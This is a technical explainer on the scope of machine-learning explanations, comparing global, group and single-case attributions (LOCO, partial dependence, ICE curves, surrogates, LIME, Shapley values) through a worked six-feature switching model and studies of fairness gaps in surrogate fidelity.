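# Explaining a model as a whole, by group or case by case, and the problem of finding the groups

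## What it means to explain a whole model, a group or a single case

A trained machine-learning model is a function that takes the features of a case, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and smoking status, and returns an output, such as a probability of disease. We write the function as f and one full list of feature values as x. A reader can see how the output depends on each feature when f is a short formula, but not when f is a neural network with millions of weights, even though every weight can be inspected. Researchers call such a model a black box, and methods in explainable AI describe its behaviour in terms a person can follow.

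Many of these descriptions are attributions. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, that measure how much each feature contributed. It is incomplete without a statement of which inputs it applies to. "Smoking matters most" might be a claim about every patient a hospital sees, about its patients over seventy, or about a single patient, and it can be true of one and false of the others. An explanation's scope is the set of inputs for which it is meant to hold. A global explanation covers the whole input space or the whole distribution of the data, a group explanation covers a subset of inputs, and an individual explanation covers the model's output on one input.

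Most papers call explanations of single cases "local", and some also use the word for explanations of small regions. Group explanations have more names than whole-model and single-case explanations combined. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, write "cohort explanation" and give "regional" as an alternative. Stiglic, Kocbek and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare*, report "cohort-specific". The statistician Christoph Molnar uses "group-wise" in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his online textbook. "Sub-group" and "meso-level" also occur.

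### One definition, three sets of inputs

A single definition can cover explanations of a whole model, a group or a single case. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, start from a region A of the input space and a class of simple candidate models, such as short rule lists. A candidate T explains the model f on A if its error in imitating f there is within a small tolerance of the lowest error any candidate achieves, and its complexity (the number of rules, say) stays under a fixed limit. T is a global explanation if A is the part of the input space where people intend to use the model, and an individual one if A is a ball of radius r around one input. Fossemò and colleagues name only these two cases, but the same definition gives a group explanation for any other A.

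Attributions also depend on how common different inputs are. Let P be the distribution of inputs. The global question is about P, the group question is about P restricted to A (the distribution that remains after discarding every input outside A), and the individual question is about a single point or its immediate neighbourhood. In *Scope of Interpretability*, another chapter of the textbook, Molnar illustrates a neighbourhood with a flat of 100 square metres. The predicted price may follow a curve over the full range of sizes, but a straight line may describe it well between 90 and 110 square metres.

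LOCO importance (for "leave one covariate out", a covariate being a feature) makes a good running measure, since one quantity serves at every scope. Lei and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, proposed it. Train one model f on all the features and a second, f₋ⱼ, on all of them except feature j. For a case with features x and true outcome y, the excess error from lacking feature j is

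|y − f₋ⱼ(x)| − |y − f(x)|.

Lei and colleagues use this number case by case as a local measure, and its mean or median over the whole distribution as a global one. To illustrate the local measure, they generated 1,000 noisy cases from a function of six features, three of which had no effect. Of the other three, one had an effect only when it was negative and another only when it was positive. Their intervals for the excess error lay above zero at the inputs where a feature had an effect, and every interval for the three features without effect contained zero.

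Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, square the errors instead of taking absolute values, and so does *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026). In that version

LOCOⱼ = E[(Y − f₋ⱼ(X))²] − E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(f(X) − f₋ⱼ(X))²],

where E stands for the average over the distribution. The last step requires each model to be the best possible under squared error, which means that it returns the average outcome given the features it has. Write Δⱼ(x) for (f(x) − f₋ⱼ(x))², the squared gap at one input. The global importance is the average of Δⱼ over all inputs, a group's importance is its average over the inputs in A, and the individual importance is Δⱼ(x) itself.

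Two other attribution methods dominate work on single cases. A Shapley value is a feature's added effect, averaged over all orders in which features could be revealed, and SHAP is a family of methods for estimating it. LIME fits a simple model, usually linear, to the black box's outputs near one input and reports the coefficients.

### The switching model

*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) uses a function small enough to solve by hand. Its six features are independent and uniform on the interval from −1 to 1. The output is x1 + x2 when x6 is negative and x3 + x4 when x6 is positive. Feature x5 has no effect. The outcome Y equals this output, with no noise.

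The derivation uses only two facts about a uniform variable on [−1, 1], that its mean is 0 and that the mean of its square is 1/3. Suppose x6 is negative, so that f(x) = x1 + x2.

- Without x1, the best guess for the missing value is its mean, 0. The reduced model returns x2, the gap is x1, and Δ1 = x1², which averages 1/3. The same goes for x2.
- Without x3, x4 or x5 the output stays put, because x6 is still there to show which formula applies. All three gaps are 0.
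- Without x6, the two formulas are equally likely. The reduced model returns ½(x1 + x2) + ½(x3 + x4), so the gap is ½(x1 + x2 − x3 − x4). Squared and averaged, the cross terms vanish and what remains is ¼ × 4 × 1/3 = 1/3.

When x6 is positive, the two pairs swap roles. Each sign occurs half the time, so the global vector is the mean of the two group vectors. In a single case with x1 = x2 = 0.2, x3 = x4 = 0.8 and x6 = −0.5, the output is 0.4. With a positive x6 it would be 1.6. A predictor without x6 returns the midpoint, 1.0, so Δ6 = 0.6² = 0.36, while Δ1 and Δ2 are each 0.2² = 0.04.

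| Scope | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Inputs with x6 negative | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Inputs with x6 positive | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| The input (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, any, −0.5) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

The global row is correct, and it shows that x5 is idle and that dropping x6 loses the most explainable variance. The output has variance 2/3, and a predictor loses half of that without x6 and a quarter without any one of x1 to x4. But the score of 1/6 for x1 averages 1/3 in one half of the input space and 0 in the other, so it describes neither half. This is aggregation bias, the error made when an average over unlike cases describes few or none of them. The global row also doesn't show that the model switches. The plain weighted sum (x1 + x2 + x3 + x4)/√2 + x6 has the same six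 global scores, because in a linear model with independent features each score is the squared coefficient times 1/3.

Other global summaries are worse. Lei and colleagues suggest the median as a more stable alternative to the mean, but the median of Δ1 is 0 because half of all inputs give exactly 0. The same holds for x2, x3 and x4, so judged by the median, none of the four features matters. The best linear surrogate for the switching model over all inputs is ½(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4), which gives x6 no weight and misses half the variance. If the candidates are linear models, this surrogate still satisfies the definition in Fossemò and colleagues, which compares T only with other models in the same class. On inputs where x6 is negative, however, the linear model x1 + x2 is exact.

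The group rows recover the model's structure, in which one pair of features matters on each side of x6 = 0, but they omit the variation within each group. Among inputs with negative x6, Δ1 ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how far x1 is from its mean, and the 1/3 is only the average.

At the single input, x6 outweighs x1 nine to one, which nobody would expect from either of the coarser explanations. But if x3 and x4 change from 0.8 to 0.2, the score of x6 drops to 0, because both formulas now give the same output of 0.4 as before. The sign of x6 still selects the formula, yet a reader with only that attribution would conclude that x6 is irrelevant and couldn't tell which other inputs this conclusion holds for. Explaining a neighbourhood instead of a point helps only if the neighbourhood is the right size. Within 0.5 of the original input, x6 is always negative and x1 + x2 is exact, but a larger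 ball includes points where the other formula applies.

### Two ways to explain a group

In *Scope of Interpretability*, Molnar gives two ways to explain a group of predictions. One can treat the group as the complete dataset and apply a global method to it, or explain each member separately and then list or combine the results. Stiglic and colleagues infer that a group explanation can be classed as global if made the first way and local if made the second. The distinction matters because the two ways can lead to different answers.

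Averaging individual scores over a group can give a different result from treating the group as its own dataset. The group rows in the table are averages of the members' individual scores, and each of those scores compares f with a reduced model built on the whole distribution, where x6 takes both signs. If the inputs with x6 negative were the whole dataset, the output would always be x1 + x2. A predictor without x6 would do just as well, so x6 would score 0 and the vector would be (1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0, 0). Only the score for x6, the feature that defines the group, differs between the two methods.

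"Leaving a feature out" means replacing it with what one would expect in its absence, and that expectation depends on the population used for comparison. If a single case is the whole dataset, nothing varies, so any model with features left out is still perfect and every feature scores 0. An explanation of a single case therefore always requires a population from outside the case, and an average of such explanations depends on that population too.

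Meng and colleagues regard this borrowing as a defect. They think two models that behave identically inside a group should get the same explanation there, but averaging individual explanations can give different ones. For example, if the switching model used 10(x3 + x4) instead of x3 + x4 for positive x6, its output for inputs with negative x6 would stay the same, but their average score for x6 would rise from 1/3 to about 16.8. Treating the group as the dataset gives x6 a score of 0 in both cases.

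There is still a case for using the borrowed population. The sign of x6 is the reason these inputs depend on x1 and x2, and an attribution of zero to x6 hides this from anyone who doesn't already know how the group was drawn. The 1/3 is the right figure for comparing the group with everybody else, while the 0 is right for explaining how members differ from one another, taking their membership for granted. A group attribution is therefore hard to interpret if it is published without its reference population.

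Amoukou and Brunel average the scores of a group's members. They prove that if a group lies wholly inside one region of a piecewise linear function, its attributions do not depend on the coefficients that apply in other regions. In the switching model this holds for x1 to x5. It can hold for x6 only if the reduced model is refitted inside the group, since their derivation of x6's score contains x3 and x4. They tried refitting and report that their method performed similarly with and without it. This is less reassuring than it seems, because their tests on functions with known answers did not score region-defining features such as x6, and x6 is the feature for which the two strategies give different results.

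### Where the groups come from

The discussion so far assumes a boundary at x6 = 0, which we know only because the function is written out. For a black box, someone has to propose the groups, sometimes a domain expert. Stiglic and colleagues describe a method called MUSE, applied to a neural network trained on depression diagnoses. A clinician picks features, in that case exercise and smoking because patients can change them, and MUSE produces a separate set of if-then rules for a subspace built on those features.

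Otherwise the groups come from a clustering algorithm, and k-means is the easiest to state. Given n points z₁, …, zₙ and a chosen number k, it looks for centres c₁, …, cₖ that minimise

Σᵢ minⱼ ‖zᵢ − cⱼ‖²,

the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. At the optimum every centre is the mean of the points assigned to it. The points can be the inputs themselves or their attributions. If they are attributions, the centre of a cluster is at the same time the average of its members' individual explanations, so that finding the groups and explaining them become one calculation.

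If the two group rows of the table are the centres and the single input's row is the point to assign, the point's squared distance is about 0.173 to the centre for negative x6 and about 0.226 to the other. The point therefore goes to the correct group, but by a small margin. If x1 and x2 had both been 0, the two distances would have been equal.

### The model and the world

The scope of an explanation determines which inputs it covers, but not whether it is about the function f or the process in the world that generated the data. Verdinelli and Wasserman distinguish three kinds of importance that people often confuse. Population importance is how much age matters in the process that generates the outcome. Algorithmic importance is how much age affected the value that a particular fitted model returned. Causal importance is how the outcome would have changed if Mary had been five years younger.

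The switching model hides the difference because its outcomes are the same as its outputs. The difference appears if we add a seventh feature, x7, that is an exact copy of x6, and leave the function unchanged. When we compute LOCO for x6, the model retrained without x6 uses x7 as the switch instead and predicts perfectly, so x6 scores 0. This is correct as a claim about the world, since x6 carries no information that x7 lacks, but false as a claim about f, because flipping the sign of x6 alone changes the output from x1 + x2 to x3 + x4. Verdinelli and Wasserman call the effect correlation distortion, and warn that users may take such a zero to mean that the function ignores the feature.

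LOCO is ambiguous here because it retrains the model without the feature being measured. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022), a paper on measuring importance when some features are numbers and others categories, points out that the retrained model is an entirely different one, which puts the comparison in doubt. According to *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024), this objection no longer applies if both models are the best possible under squared error, because the retrained model then behaves just like the original with the missing feature averaged out, given the values of the others. In that case, a non-zero LOCO score shows that the feature carries information about the outcome that the other features do not. A score of zero does not rule this out, because a feature that altered only the spread of outcomes and not their average would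 also score 0 under squared error.

Trained models are seldom the best possible, and it is usually impossible to tell how far short they fall. In *Methods Overview*, Molnar describes a stack of layers with the world at the bottom, followed by data, the model and the explanation. He writes that anyone who reads an interpretable model instead of the data assumes that the model's structure reflects the world. Several models often predict about equally well but have different interpretations, so it is unclear which one to read this way. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) recommends studying the data-generating process before the model to reveal discrepancies between the two.

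Amoukou and Brunel estimate f and f₋ⱼ by fitting XGBoost, a widely used tree-based learner, to a fixed table of inputs and outputs, without needing to query the original model. The same code produces scores about the model if the output column contains the model's predictions, or about the world if it contains recorded outcomes.

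## The case for explaining the whole input space

People who approve, regulate or maintain a model mostly want to know how it will treat future cases. A bank's auditor signs off a lending model before next year's applicants apply, and a developer releases a new version before anyone uses it. An explanation of one past decision doesn't apply to those cases unless someone also argues that they resemble the past one. A global explanation covers them, as long as they come from the same distribution.

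Some questions are about populations. The demographic parity gap, for instance, is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, so it can't be calculated from a single prediction. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and Zhang, 2019) reports an experiment in which more than 160 crowd workers judged a model's fairness with the help of four kinds of explanation. It concludes that the kind of explanation that best exposes problems throughout a model may differ from the kind that best exposes problems in particular cases. This supports providing global explanations, but not relying on them alone.

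One statement is also easier to check and remember than thousands. "Feature x5 never changes the output" is true of the switching model, and one counterexample would refute it. A thousand individual explanations in which x5 scores 0 don't show that it will score 0 for the next input. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, add that anyone who can interpret a model globally can explain a single prediction. That holds for a complete rule, such as the switching model's formula, but not for a summary. For example, nobody can work out the scores of a particular input from the global LOCO scores. Carrillo and colleagues concede that, for very complex models, most global methods only help people understand the model in parts.

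The statistical argument is that a population quantity can be estimated from a sample with a stated error. Amoukou and Brunel, whose own method explains regions, say that global measures have strong consistency results, meaning that the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows. They cite Williamson and colleagues, who showed that an estimate of LOCO importance supports valid confidence intervals under regularity conditions. In the switching model, if both the full and the reduced model are exact, the gap Δ1 has mean 1/6 and standard deviation 0.27, so 1,000 random inputs give a 95% interval of about 0.017 on either side of 1/6. The proof needs conditions because real models are themselves estimates.

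### Partial dependence and its individual curves

Partial dependence, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, answers the question of how the average output changes with one feature. Choose a feature j and a value v. Overwrite feature j with v in every row of the data, leave the other columns alone, run the model on all n altered rows and average the outputs:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, the other features of row i).

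Repeating this over a grid of values gives the partial dependence curve. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed drawing one curve per row instead of averaging. The average of these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves is the partial dependence curve.

The curve shows what the model would return on average if every case had the value v. It describes f, not the world, since nobody retrains the model. It is less useful when features are correlated, because overwriting one column creates cases that rarely occur, such as a two-year-old who weighs 80 kilograms. Carrillo and colleagues say that accumulated local effects, a later method that plots differences in predictions instead of averages, can reduce this problem.

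In the switching model, the partial dependence at x1 = v is v/2, because the model returns v plus something that averages 0 for half the rows and doesn't use x1 for the other half. The ICE curves for x1 have slope 1 where x6 is negative and slope 0 where it is positive, so none has the partial dependence's slope of ½. The partial dependence of x6, the feature with the highest LOCO score, is flat because both formulas average 0.

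### Dividing up the variance

A developer can use LOCO importance to see how much accuracy would be lost without a feature, but the scores don't divide up the output's variance. In the switching model, the global scores add up to 1, while the variance is only 2/3. The scores for x1 and x6 both include the variance that the two features explain jointly, because that part is lost when either is missing.

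Shapley effects remove the double counting. Let v(S) be the share of the output's variance that the best predictor explains when it has only the features in the set S:

v(S) = Var(E[Y | X_S]) / Var(Y).

A feature's Shapley effect is the increase in v when that feature is revealed, averaged over all orders of revealing the features. For the switching model, it is easiest to work with the variance itself and divide by 2/3 at the end.

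- While x6 is hidden, revealing x1 explains 1/12, the variance of x1/2. Once x6 is known, revealing x1 explains 1/6. Each situation arises in half of the orders, so x1 receives 1/8, and so do x2, x3 and x4.
- Revealing x6 first explains nothing. Revealed later, it adds 1/12 for each of x1 to x4 that is already known. On average two of them are, so x6 receives 1/6.

The Shapley effects add up to 4 × 1/8 + 1/6 = 2/3, the total variance. x6 accounts for a quarter of it and each of x1 to x4 for three sixteenths. The ratio of x6 to x1 is therefore 4 to 3, compared with 2 to 1 under LOCO. Both ratios are right, but LOCO measures the loss from dropping one feature, while the Shapley effect measures a share of a fixed total. Neither measure shows whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

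### A readable model in place of the black box

To build a global surrogate, one runs the black box f on a set of inputs and trains a readable model g, such as a short decision tree, to reproduce the outputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1995 for extracting trees from neural networks, among the early methods. The modeller then measures how well g imitates f, usually on inputs held back from training. Most papers call this fidelity, which is faithfulness measured by comparing outputs. For numerical outputs a common measure is

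R² = 1 − E[(f(X) − g(X))²] / Var(f(X)),

which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than returning f's average.

A surrogate with high fidelity lets a reader predict what f will return on inputs like the tested ones. For some models, a surrogate can match f on every input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that converts any random forest or boosted ensemble of trees into the smallest single tree with the same outputs, though that tree may still be too large to read.

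A surrogate g can have high fidelity to f while using different features. When the data include x7, the copy of x6, a surrogate that switches on x7 agrees with the switching model on every row, even though the model never uses x7. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which tests open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, found that models with similar predictions did not necessarily have similar attributions.

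Fidelity also does not make g a good account of the world. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it with an R² of 0.92. The surrogate's R² against the true costs was only 0.67, while a linear model fitted directly to the data reached 0.78. If the network had been the best possible predictor, the two linear models would have matched in a large enough sample.

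### When the average describes no case

The main objection to explaining the whole input space is aggregation bias. Suppose a model returns x2 when x1 is positive and −x2 when x1 is negative, and the two features are independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. The partial dependence of x2 at a value v is the model's average output when x2 is set to v in every row. The model then returns v for half the rows and −v for the other half, which average to 0. The partial dependence curve is therefore flat at zero, although every ICE curve is a straight line with slope +1 or −1.

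| Global summary of x2 × sign(x1) | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | flat at 0 | flat at 0 |
| Weight in the best linear surrogate | 0 | 0 |
| LOCO importance | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley effect, as a share of the variance | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A reader with only the two partial dependence curves would conclude that the model ignores its inputs. The linear surrogate returns 0 for every input, but its R² is also 0, so the reader can at least tell not to trust it. LOCO and Shapley effects avoid the cancellation because they use squares. Without x1 the best guess is 0, so the squared error is x2², which averages 1/3, the whole variance of the output. These scores show that x2 matters a great deal, but not that its effect reverses.

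Goldstein and colleagues produced the same failure with a fitted model. They trained a boosted tree ensemble on 1,000 cases from a noisy process in which the effect of one feature was +5 or −5, depending on the sign of another. The partial dependence plot showed no meaningful relationship, while the ICE curves rose or fell in nearly straight lines. They also found the problem in a random forest that predicted house prices around Boston. The partial dependence of price on the age of an area's homes was nearly flat, but the individual curves diverged by up to about 14% of the range of prices. Colouring the curves by number of rooms showed that predicted prices tended to rise with age in areas with larger homes and to fall in the others.

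### Interaction measures and ICE plots as a reply

Defenders of global explanation can answer that nobody has to rely on an average alone. If a feature doesn't interact with the others, all its ICE curves have the same shape and differ only in height, so curves of different shapes show that it does interact. Interaction can also be measured with a single number. For independent features, the variance of the partial dependence curve is what a feature explains by itself, and LOCO importance is that amount plus everything the feature explains jointly with others. The difference between them measures interaction. It is 1/3 for x2 in the example above. It also distinguishes the switching model from the plain weighted sum that had the same six LOCO scores. In the switching model it is 1/12 for each of x1 to x4 and 1/3 for x6, while in the weighted sum it is 0 for every feature.

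The reply guards against being misled, but it doesn't restore the single statement that made global explanation attractive. An interaction score of 1/3 for x6 doesn't show that the rule changes at x6 = 0, or what the rule is on either side. The score also depends on the features being independent. When the data include x7, a copy of x6, the LOCO importance of x6 and the variance of its partial dependence curve are both 0, so the interaction seems to vanish.

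ICE plots keep the information, but the reader has to organise it. The curves for x1 in the switching model form two bundles, but the plot doesn't show that x6 determines which bundle a curve belongs to. Goldstein and colleagues had to choose the number of rooms, and a cut at its median, before they could describe the pattern in the Boston data. Methods that split ICE curves with a tree automate this choice. *Interpretabilité des modèles* (2020), a French study of explanation methods for insurance, notes that the plot quickly becomes overcrowded with many individuals. A reader who has sorted the curves into two bundles and described each one has produced a group explanation.

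### Surrogates that fit some groups better than others

Aggregation bias can also affect some cases more than others. If the switching model's inputs are changed so that x6 is negative in 90% of cases, the best linear surrogate becomes 0.9(x1 + x2) + 0.1(x3 + x4). Its R² is 0.82 overall, but 0.98 among the 90% and −0.62 among the remaining 10%, a difference that can't be seen from the overall figure. For the 10%, the surrogate is worse than returning the average output every time.

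Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested whether this happens with real data. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on half of each of four data sets. On a further 30%, they fitted a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, and a small decision tree as global surrogates for each black box. They kept a tenth of the data for the final test. Fidelity here is the share of test cases in which the surrogate and the black box make the same yes-or-no prediction. For the neural networks, the table gives overall fidelity minus the fidelity for the group where it was lowest, in percentage points.

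| Predicted outcome | Groups | GAM | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 2, by sex | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | 5, by race | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | 2, by sex | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | 2, by race | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The large gaps come from one data set. The 21% gap that the paper reports up front is from the same data, but it is for LIME, which explains single predictions. The test set has only about 2,000 students in five groups, so the worst of these small groups will look bad partly by chance. Chance probably doesn't fully explain the large gaps, because the GAM's gap on this data set was only 0.9 points when the black box was a logistic regression. The worst-served group was not always the minority.

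The size of a gap also depends on the measure. For deaths in intensive care, the tree that imitated the logistic regression had a gap between the sexes of 0.6 points in accuracy but 8.1 points in AUROC, which measures how well the tree ranks cases the regression classifies as positive above the rest.

An auditor who uses a surrogate to judge a black box's fairness needs the surrogate's errors to be balanced between groups. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate's demographic parity gap equals the black box's gap plus the difference between the two groups' average errors, where an error is the surrogate's prediction minus the black box's. If a surrogate predicts favourable outcomes 3 points too often for women and 3 points too seldom for men, it misstates the gap by 6 points, even though its errors average to zero across equal numbers of women and men. In the bar exam data, the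 average error of the tree imitating the neural network differed between groups by 4.9 points, averaged over pairs of groups.

The same team simulated an admissions officer who relies on such explanations, and larger fidelity gaps led to larger gaps in the accuracy of decisions. This is weak evidence about real officers, because the simulation's figures for human behaviour came from studies of a different task.

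Other studies of such gaps have mostly examined explanations of single predictions. In concurrent work, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (*Fairness via Explanation Quality*, 2022) found gaps more likely when the model was complex and non-linear. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, 2024) varied the data in simulations and found that LIME's gaps grew when the relation between features and outcome differed more between groups, as it does on the two sides of x6 = 0. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (*Gender Bias in Explainability*, 2025) found gender gaps with six attribution methods on five language models, even in models trained only on unbiased data.

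Newer evidence on global surrogates is more limited. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of homes by income, then measured how well a linear surrogate imitated it. The R² was about 0.65 in the middle 80% and in the richest tenth, but 0.289 in the poorest tenth. Both tenths lay outside the training data, so the result is as much about unfamiliar inputs as about income. Two papers on language models measure other properties. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how much a model's written justification changes with the decision, and *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) compares how well explanations match human reasons.

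Attempts to close the gaps have had mixed results. Balagopalan and colleagues oversampled the smaller groups when training the tree surrogates, which helped in some cases but made the gap substantially larger in at least one. When they retrained the neural network for the bar exam data to be fairer, the tree's average gap between groups fell from 7.4 points to 0.8 in accuracy but rose from 5.8 to 7.0 in AUROC. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends marking the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. Another option is to fit one surrogate per group, as *Petal-X* (2024) did for a heart-risk score that already had separate versions for men and women. Its developers measured fidelity by rank correlation with the original score and judged both surrogates adequate.

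## The case for explaining single examples

When a bank refuses someone a loan, she wants to know why. A global importance score for income doesn't tell her whether her own income counted against her. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for each refusal. They may not just say that the applicant fell short of the required score. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act provides a similar right to an explanation of individual decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems.

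A simple description can also be accurate near one input even when none is accurate everywhere. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME for this reason, since explanations of a whole complex model that are both faithful and readable remain hard to find. In the switching model, x1 + x2 accurately describes the model's behavior near any input where x6 is well below 0.

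One explanation can expose a general fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. The explanation of a single post showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. A single faithful explanation is enough to prove that a model sometimes uses a feature.

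### What would have to change

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a case that would alter the decision. Carrillo and colleagues note that such explanations are simple and offer recourse to people who received an unfavourable decision. Suppose a lender approves every application that the switching model scores at 1 or more. The input used throughout, (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, any, −0.5), scores 0.4, so the lender refuses it. Raising x1 and x2 to 0.5 each would bring the score to 1, and moving x6 from −0.5 to just above 0 would bring it to 1.6.

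The change to x1 and x2 is smaller in straight-line distance (0.42 against 0.5), but the change to x6 is smaller if one adds up the changes to each feature (0.5 against 0.6). Neither involves x3 or x4. The advice doesn't carry over to everyone else, because an applicant with a positive x6 would gain nothing from raising x1 and x2. Counterfactuals therefore suit single cases better than populations.

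### How LIME works

LIME needs only the ability to run the model f on new inputs. To explain f at an input x, it proceeds as follows.

1. Make many altered copies z of x. For a text, this means deleting random words. For a table of numbers, the original implementation draws each feature separately from its distribution in the data.
2. Run f on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from x, usually exp(−D²/σ²). The width σ determines how quickly the weight falls.
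4. Fit a linear model g with at most K features, choosing its coefficients to minimise the weighted squared error Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))².
5. Report the coefficients of g.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose workings they knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews, limiting each model to at most ten words for any review, and LIME recovered over 90% of those words. But the result of step 4 depends on σ, as the switching model shows. If g is fitted to the raw feature values without a limit on K, its coefficient for x1 and x2 equals the weighted share of copies with negative x6, and its coefficient for x3 and x4 equals the remaining share. The last column of the table gives the number of equally weighted copies to which the weighted copies are equivalent, for 5,000 draws and x5 = 0.

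| Width σ | Coefficient of x1 and x2 | Coefficient of x3 and x4 | Effective copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | about 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.09 | about 100 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 | about 3 |

A wide kernel mixes the two formulas, and in the limit it gives all four features a coefficient of ½, as the global surrogate does. A narrow kernel isolates the right formula but leaves almost no data to fit it. Drawing the copies closer to x would help, but someone would still have to know how close they need to be.

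### How Shapley values work

A Shapley effect averages changes in explained variance, while the Shapley value of a single case averages changes in the expected output. Let v(S) now stand for the expected output when the features in the set S have the values they have in x and the others are unknown. With p features, the Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

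where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. The values of all the features add up to f(x) minus the average output.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call Shapley values of this kind SHAP values and argue for them using three properties. The attributions must add up to the output, an absent feature must receive zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. Among attributions that are sums of one term per feature, only Shapley values satisfy all three for a given v.

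They also showed that a regression like LIME's returns Shapley values if the copies have particular weights. Those weights do not measure closeness to x. With six features, a copy that keeps one of x's values and replaces the other five gets the same weight as a copy that keeps five and replaces one.

The uniqueness result doesn't settle what v should be. The values of the unknown features normally come from a sample of other cases, called the background data. One can draw them from all background cases or only from those that agree with x on the known features. The two choices are equivalent when features are independent, but not otherwise. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) illustrates the difference with a removal firm's model that recommends every man and no woman, regardless of lifting ability. In the example, 90% of applicants are men and all good lifters are men. For a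 man who lifts well, drawing from all cases attributes 0.10 to sex and 0 to lifting. Drawing only from matching cases attributes 0.05 to each, because knowing that an applicant lifts well is enough to infer that he is a man.

*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends the first choice for explaining the model and the second for explaining the wider system, where impossible combinations of features would cause trouble. The second choice can make a discriminatory model appear to rely as much on a legitimate feature as on the one it discriminates on.

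### A feature the model does not use

The features of the switching model are independent, so the dispute about v doesn't arise. Their means are all 0. If x6 is unknown, both formulas are equally likely, and v(S) is half the sum of whichever of x1 to x4 are known. Once x6 = −0.5 is known, v(S) is the sum of whichever of x1 and x2 are known. Each feature comes before x6 in half of the orders.

- Revealing x1 adds 0.1 before x6 is known and 0.2 afterwards, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The same goes for x2.
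- Revealing x3 adds 0.4 before x6 is known and nothing afterwards, so its value is 0.20. The same goes for x4.
- Revealing x6 adds half of the known part of x1 + x2 and removes half of the known part of x3 + x4. On average half of each pair is known, so x6 receives ½ × 0.2 − ½ × 0.8 = −0.30.
- Revealing x5 never changes anything, so it receives 0.

The vector is (0.15, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20, 0, −0.30), and its entries add up to the output of 0.4. The model doesn't use x3 and x4 at this input, yet they rank above x1 and x2, which it does use. This happens because, in the orders where x6 is still hidden, the calculation averages over inputs where the other formula applies. The individual LOCO scores avoid this error because they hide one feature at a time, so x6 is known whenever x3 is hidden.

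Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version. Their theorem covers functions that are linear on each of several boxes, with independent features. For a feature j that doesn't set the boundary of any box, the formula reduces to

φⱼ = (xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) × Σₖ cₖ aⱼₖ,

where aⱼₖ is the feature's coefficient in box k. The weight cₖ is the chance of landing in box k when the features revealed before j are fixed at their values in x and the rest are drawn at random, averaged over all orders. The weights add up to 1, and every box that contains any cases has a positive weight, because in some orders j comes first. A Shapley value therefore uses an average of the feature's coefficients over the whole input space, tilted towards the box that contains x. At the input above, the tilt is ¾ to ¼, which gives 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 for x1 and 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for x3.

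Amoukou and Brunel describe features like x3 as irrelevant both locally and globally. They count a feature as globally relevant only if it sets a boundary, but x3 does affect the output on the other side of x6 = 0. They also take the result to cover piecewise linear neural networks, although the theorem assumes boxes and the regions of such networks usually have slanted sides. The averaging over other regions would occur in these networks too.

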